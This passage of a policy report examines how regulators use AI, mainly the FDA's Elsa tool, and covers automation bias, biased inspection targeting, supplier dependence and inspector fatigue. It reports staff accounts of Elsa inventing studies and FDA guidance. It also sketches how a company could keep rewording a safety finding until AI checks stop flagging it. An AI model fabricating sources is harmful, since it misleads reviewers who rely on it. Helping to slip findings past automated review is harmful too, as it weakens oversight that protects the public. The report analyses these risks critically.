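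Some staff found the early version of Elsa accurate and helpful, while others got wrong answers (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*). FDA officials said that same month that Elsa could not hallucinate when staff used it on document libraries, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Gizmodo reported that of six current and former employees CNN interviewed in July, three described Elsa as useful for tasks such as meeting notes, but three said it invented studies.

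Elsa also made up official guidance. In *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, one reviewer told NOTUS that Elsa had seemed to quote an FDA document so believably that colleagues searched the agency's network for it. The reviewer stopped using Elsa for letters to drug companies that cite FDA guidance. These are a few people's accounts from Elsa's first weeks, so they cannot show how often it makes things up today.

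Part of the problem was that Elsa could not open many of the documents that reviewers needed (NBC Palm Springs carried this part of CNN's report). In May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and began connecting it to a new platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data sources. With access to the files, Elsa should invent fewer documents, but its remaining errors may be harder to notice. A reviewer can search for a study to find out whether it exists, but has to read it to find out whether Elsa has described it correctly.

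Elsa can also mislead a reviewer without making a factual error. Steven Musser, an FDA official, told the May conference that an AI tool might report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without considering which studies were better. If the 100 were small and badly designed and the three were large trials, an accurate count would mislead the reviewer.

The FDA says that human experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, analyses and outputs. Doing so requires enough staff. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) notes that the government dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 before rehiring some of them. It also raises the concern that reviewers will lose skill if they read less of the original evidence. The Polish colonoscopy study makes this concern reasonable, but nobody appears to have measured FDA reviewers'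 skills before and after Elsa.

AI use at the FDA has spread quickly. The FDA said that more than 70% of staff were using Elsa voluntarily by December 2025, and the health secretary testified in April 2026 that more than 90% of reviewers were using AI. It is less clear who is in charge of it. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner who promoted Elsa, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer have all left.

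### New Zealand's warning about automation bias

In *Opportunities and risks*, New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation warns regulators about automation bias and says that people who let AI do their thinking exercise less judgement of their own. It advises regulators to start by using AI for tasks where they can easily find and correct errors. A companion document, *AI in Regulation*, adds that decisions can "drift toward automation" without anyone choosing this, and that responsibility stays with the official who has legal authority, not the software's supplier.

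The ministry also suggests a test: regulators are relying too much on an AI output if they cannot explain how it informed a decision or why they accepted it. Failing this test probably does indicate overreliance, but passing it is weak evidence against it, because most of the analysts in the farm advisory trial could fluently justify their choices using arguments that the agent had given them.

Like the EU's AI Act, the guidance focuses on people who trust AI too much, but the American restaurant inspectors trusted it too little. The ministry's evidence that reliance erodes judgement is also indirect, because the research it cites is on AI users in general, not regulators.

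### Looking where the software can see

An agency that depends on software may pay less attention to problems the software cannot detect. The CMA's agent can find a fee that appears at checkout, but would probably miss a shop that refuses refunds over the phone. If managers judge the consumer team by the number of cases it opens, staff will have good reason to work on checkout fees.

Software that learns from past inspections can also repeat their flaws. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equally dirty restaurants, but one has a strict inspector who records 12 points per visit and the other a lenient one who records six. An algorithm that ranks all the city's restaurants by past violations will send most visits to the strict inspector's neighbourhood, and the violations found there will seem to confirm the ranking. The 2016 pilot limited this problem by ranking restaurants within each neighbourhood.

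Something similar happened in Chicago, which used a model to schedule restaurant inspections. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) found that the model treated inspections differently depending on who had carried them out, so some areas benefited more than others from the faster discovery of serious violations. This is evidence that inspectors' attention was uneven, but not that it narrows over time, which no agency appears to have tracked.

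In April 2026, the FDA began a pilot that gives shortened, one-day inspections to some facilities that AI rates as low-risk. Sidley reports in *FDA's Elsa at Eleven Months* that the agency had done more than 40 by May, and that most found nothing that required action. This could be because the facilities are safe, or because one day is too short to find their problems. Inspectors can extend a visit, but only if they notice a reason to. The FDA could learn more by giving full inspections to a few of the low-risk facilities, chosen at random.

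Random inspections would help other agencies too, with a modest loss in violations found. If the city in the pilot had followed the algorithms for 90% of its visits and chosen the rest at random, it would have lost about 4% of the violation points, assuming random restaurants were as dirty as the inspectors' own picks. In return, it would have learned what the algorithms were missing.

### Companies that write for the software

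Companies are already preparing for AI review. Turow advises them to run their submissions through AI before filing and fix whatever the FDA's tools are likely to flag. Wagner recommends consistent terminology, clear cross-references and conclusions that trace back to the data. A human reviewer would welcome all of these changes.

A company could use the same method to hide a weakness. It could keep rewording an awkward safety finding until its own AI stopped flagging it, then hope the FDA's tool would miss it too. It could also sponsor many small, weak studies if it thought the tool counted papers without judging their quality. Lawyers do recommend preparing for AI review, but there is no evidence so far that a company has got a safety problem past a regulator this way.

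Companies have always learned what human inspectors look for, but AI could let them test 500 versions of the same paragraph, which they cannot ask an inspector to read. Secrecy would make gaming harder, and the FDA does not tell facilities whether they are in the one-day pilot. But New Zealand's ministry wants regulators to be open about how their models work, and a business facing a penalty has a strong claim to that information. An agency could disclose what data its tool uses and explain individual decisions afterwards. To limit gaming, it could also vary its prompts and have people read some submissions without AI.

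### Depending on a supplier

Elsa originally ran on Anthropic's Claude. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Clinical Leader (2026). The health department, which includes the FDA, then cut off employees' access. One FDA employee told NOTUS that the decision would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts" (*HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic's Claude*). Elsa moved to Google's Gemini in March.

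The FDA released a new version of Elsa about two months later, so changing suppliers was possible. But a different model may summarise the same evidence differently, and a company whose application was under review in March could have had parts of it processed by different models. The FDA has a system for testing models' outputs against its own data. Publishing the results for both models would show whether the change mattered.

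This disruption came from the government's quarrel with a supplier. A different problem could arise when the agency also regulates the supplier. The FDA now relies on Google, which sells Fitbit devices with a heart-rhythm feature that needed FDA clearance. Officials might hesitate to act against a company whose software they need every day, or the company might learn how they think by working with them. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, told NOTUS that partnerships with technology companies could create serious conflicts of interest, but that avoiding such partnerships could leave the agency without the best technology.

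No evidence has emerged that the FDA has treated Google more leniently because of Elsa. Leniency would be hard to detect, since agencies rarely announce investigations they decide not to open. Keeping a second model ready would reduce the pressure to be lenient. The agency could also bar staff who manage the AI contract from decisions about the supplier's products.

### What inspectors miss without AI

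Inspection without AI also has serious flaws. Inspectors get tired. Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel, then both Harvard researchers, found that inspections likely to run past the end of a shift produced 5.1% fewer citations than the day's first inspection, according to The Counter. Many departments also have too few inspectors. Glaeser and colleagues interviewed 29 departments in their first round, and 76% were behind on their inspections.

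Software can help with coverage more easily than with tiredness. An algorithm can send an inspector to a dirtier restaurant, but it cannot make a tired inspector check the kitchen thoroughly. AI does not guarantee consistency either. Musser pointed out that AI tools can answer the same question differently each time, so two reviewers with similar applications might get different summaries.

The case for using an algorithm to choose which restaurants to inspect is strong, and the simple one needed only records that the city already had. It is harder to decide how much freedom inspectors should have to override it. They sometimes have information that the algorithm lacks, for instance that a restaurant near a stadium gets much busier when the baseball season starts. But the pilot city let inspectors override the list at will and gained little from it.

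A department could let inspectors override the algorithm if they record a reason, and then compare what they find at the places they chose with what they find at the places the algorithm chose. It would need roughly 30 visits of each kind to detect a gap as large as the one in the pilot. At the pilot's pace, those visits would take one inspector about half a year. The department could then give more freedom to inspectors whose choices turned out better than the algorithm's, and less to the others. FDA reviewers would be much harder to assess this way, because a mistake in approving a drug may take years to discover.
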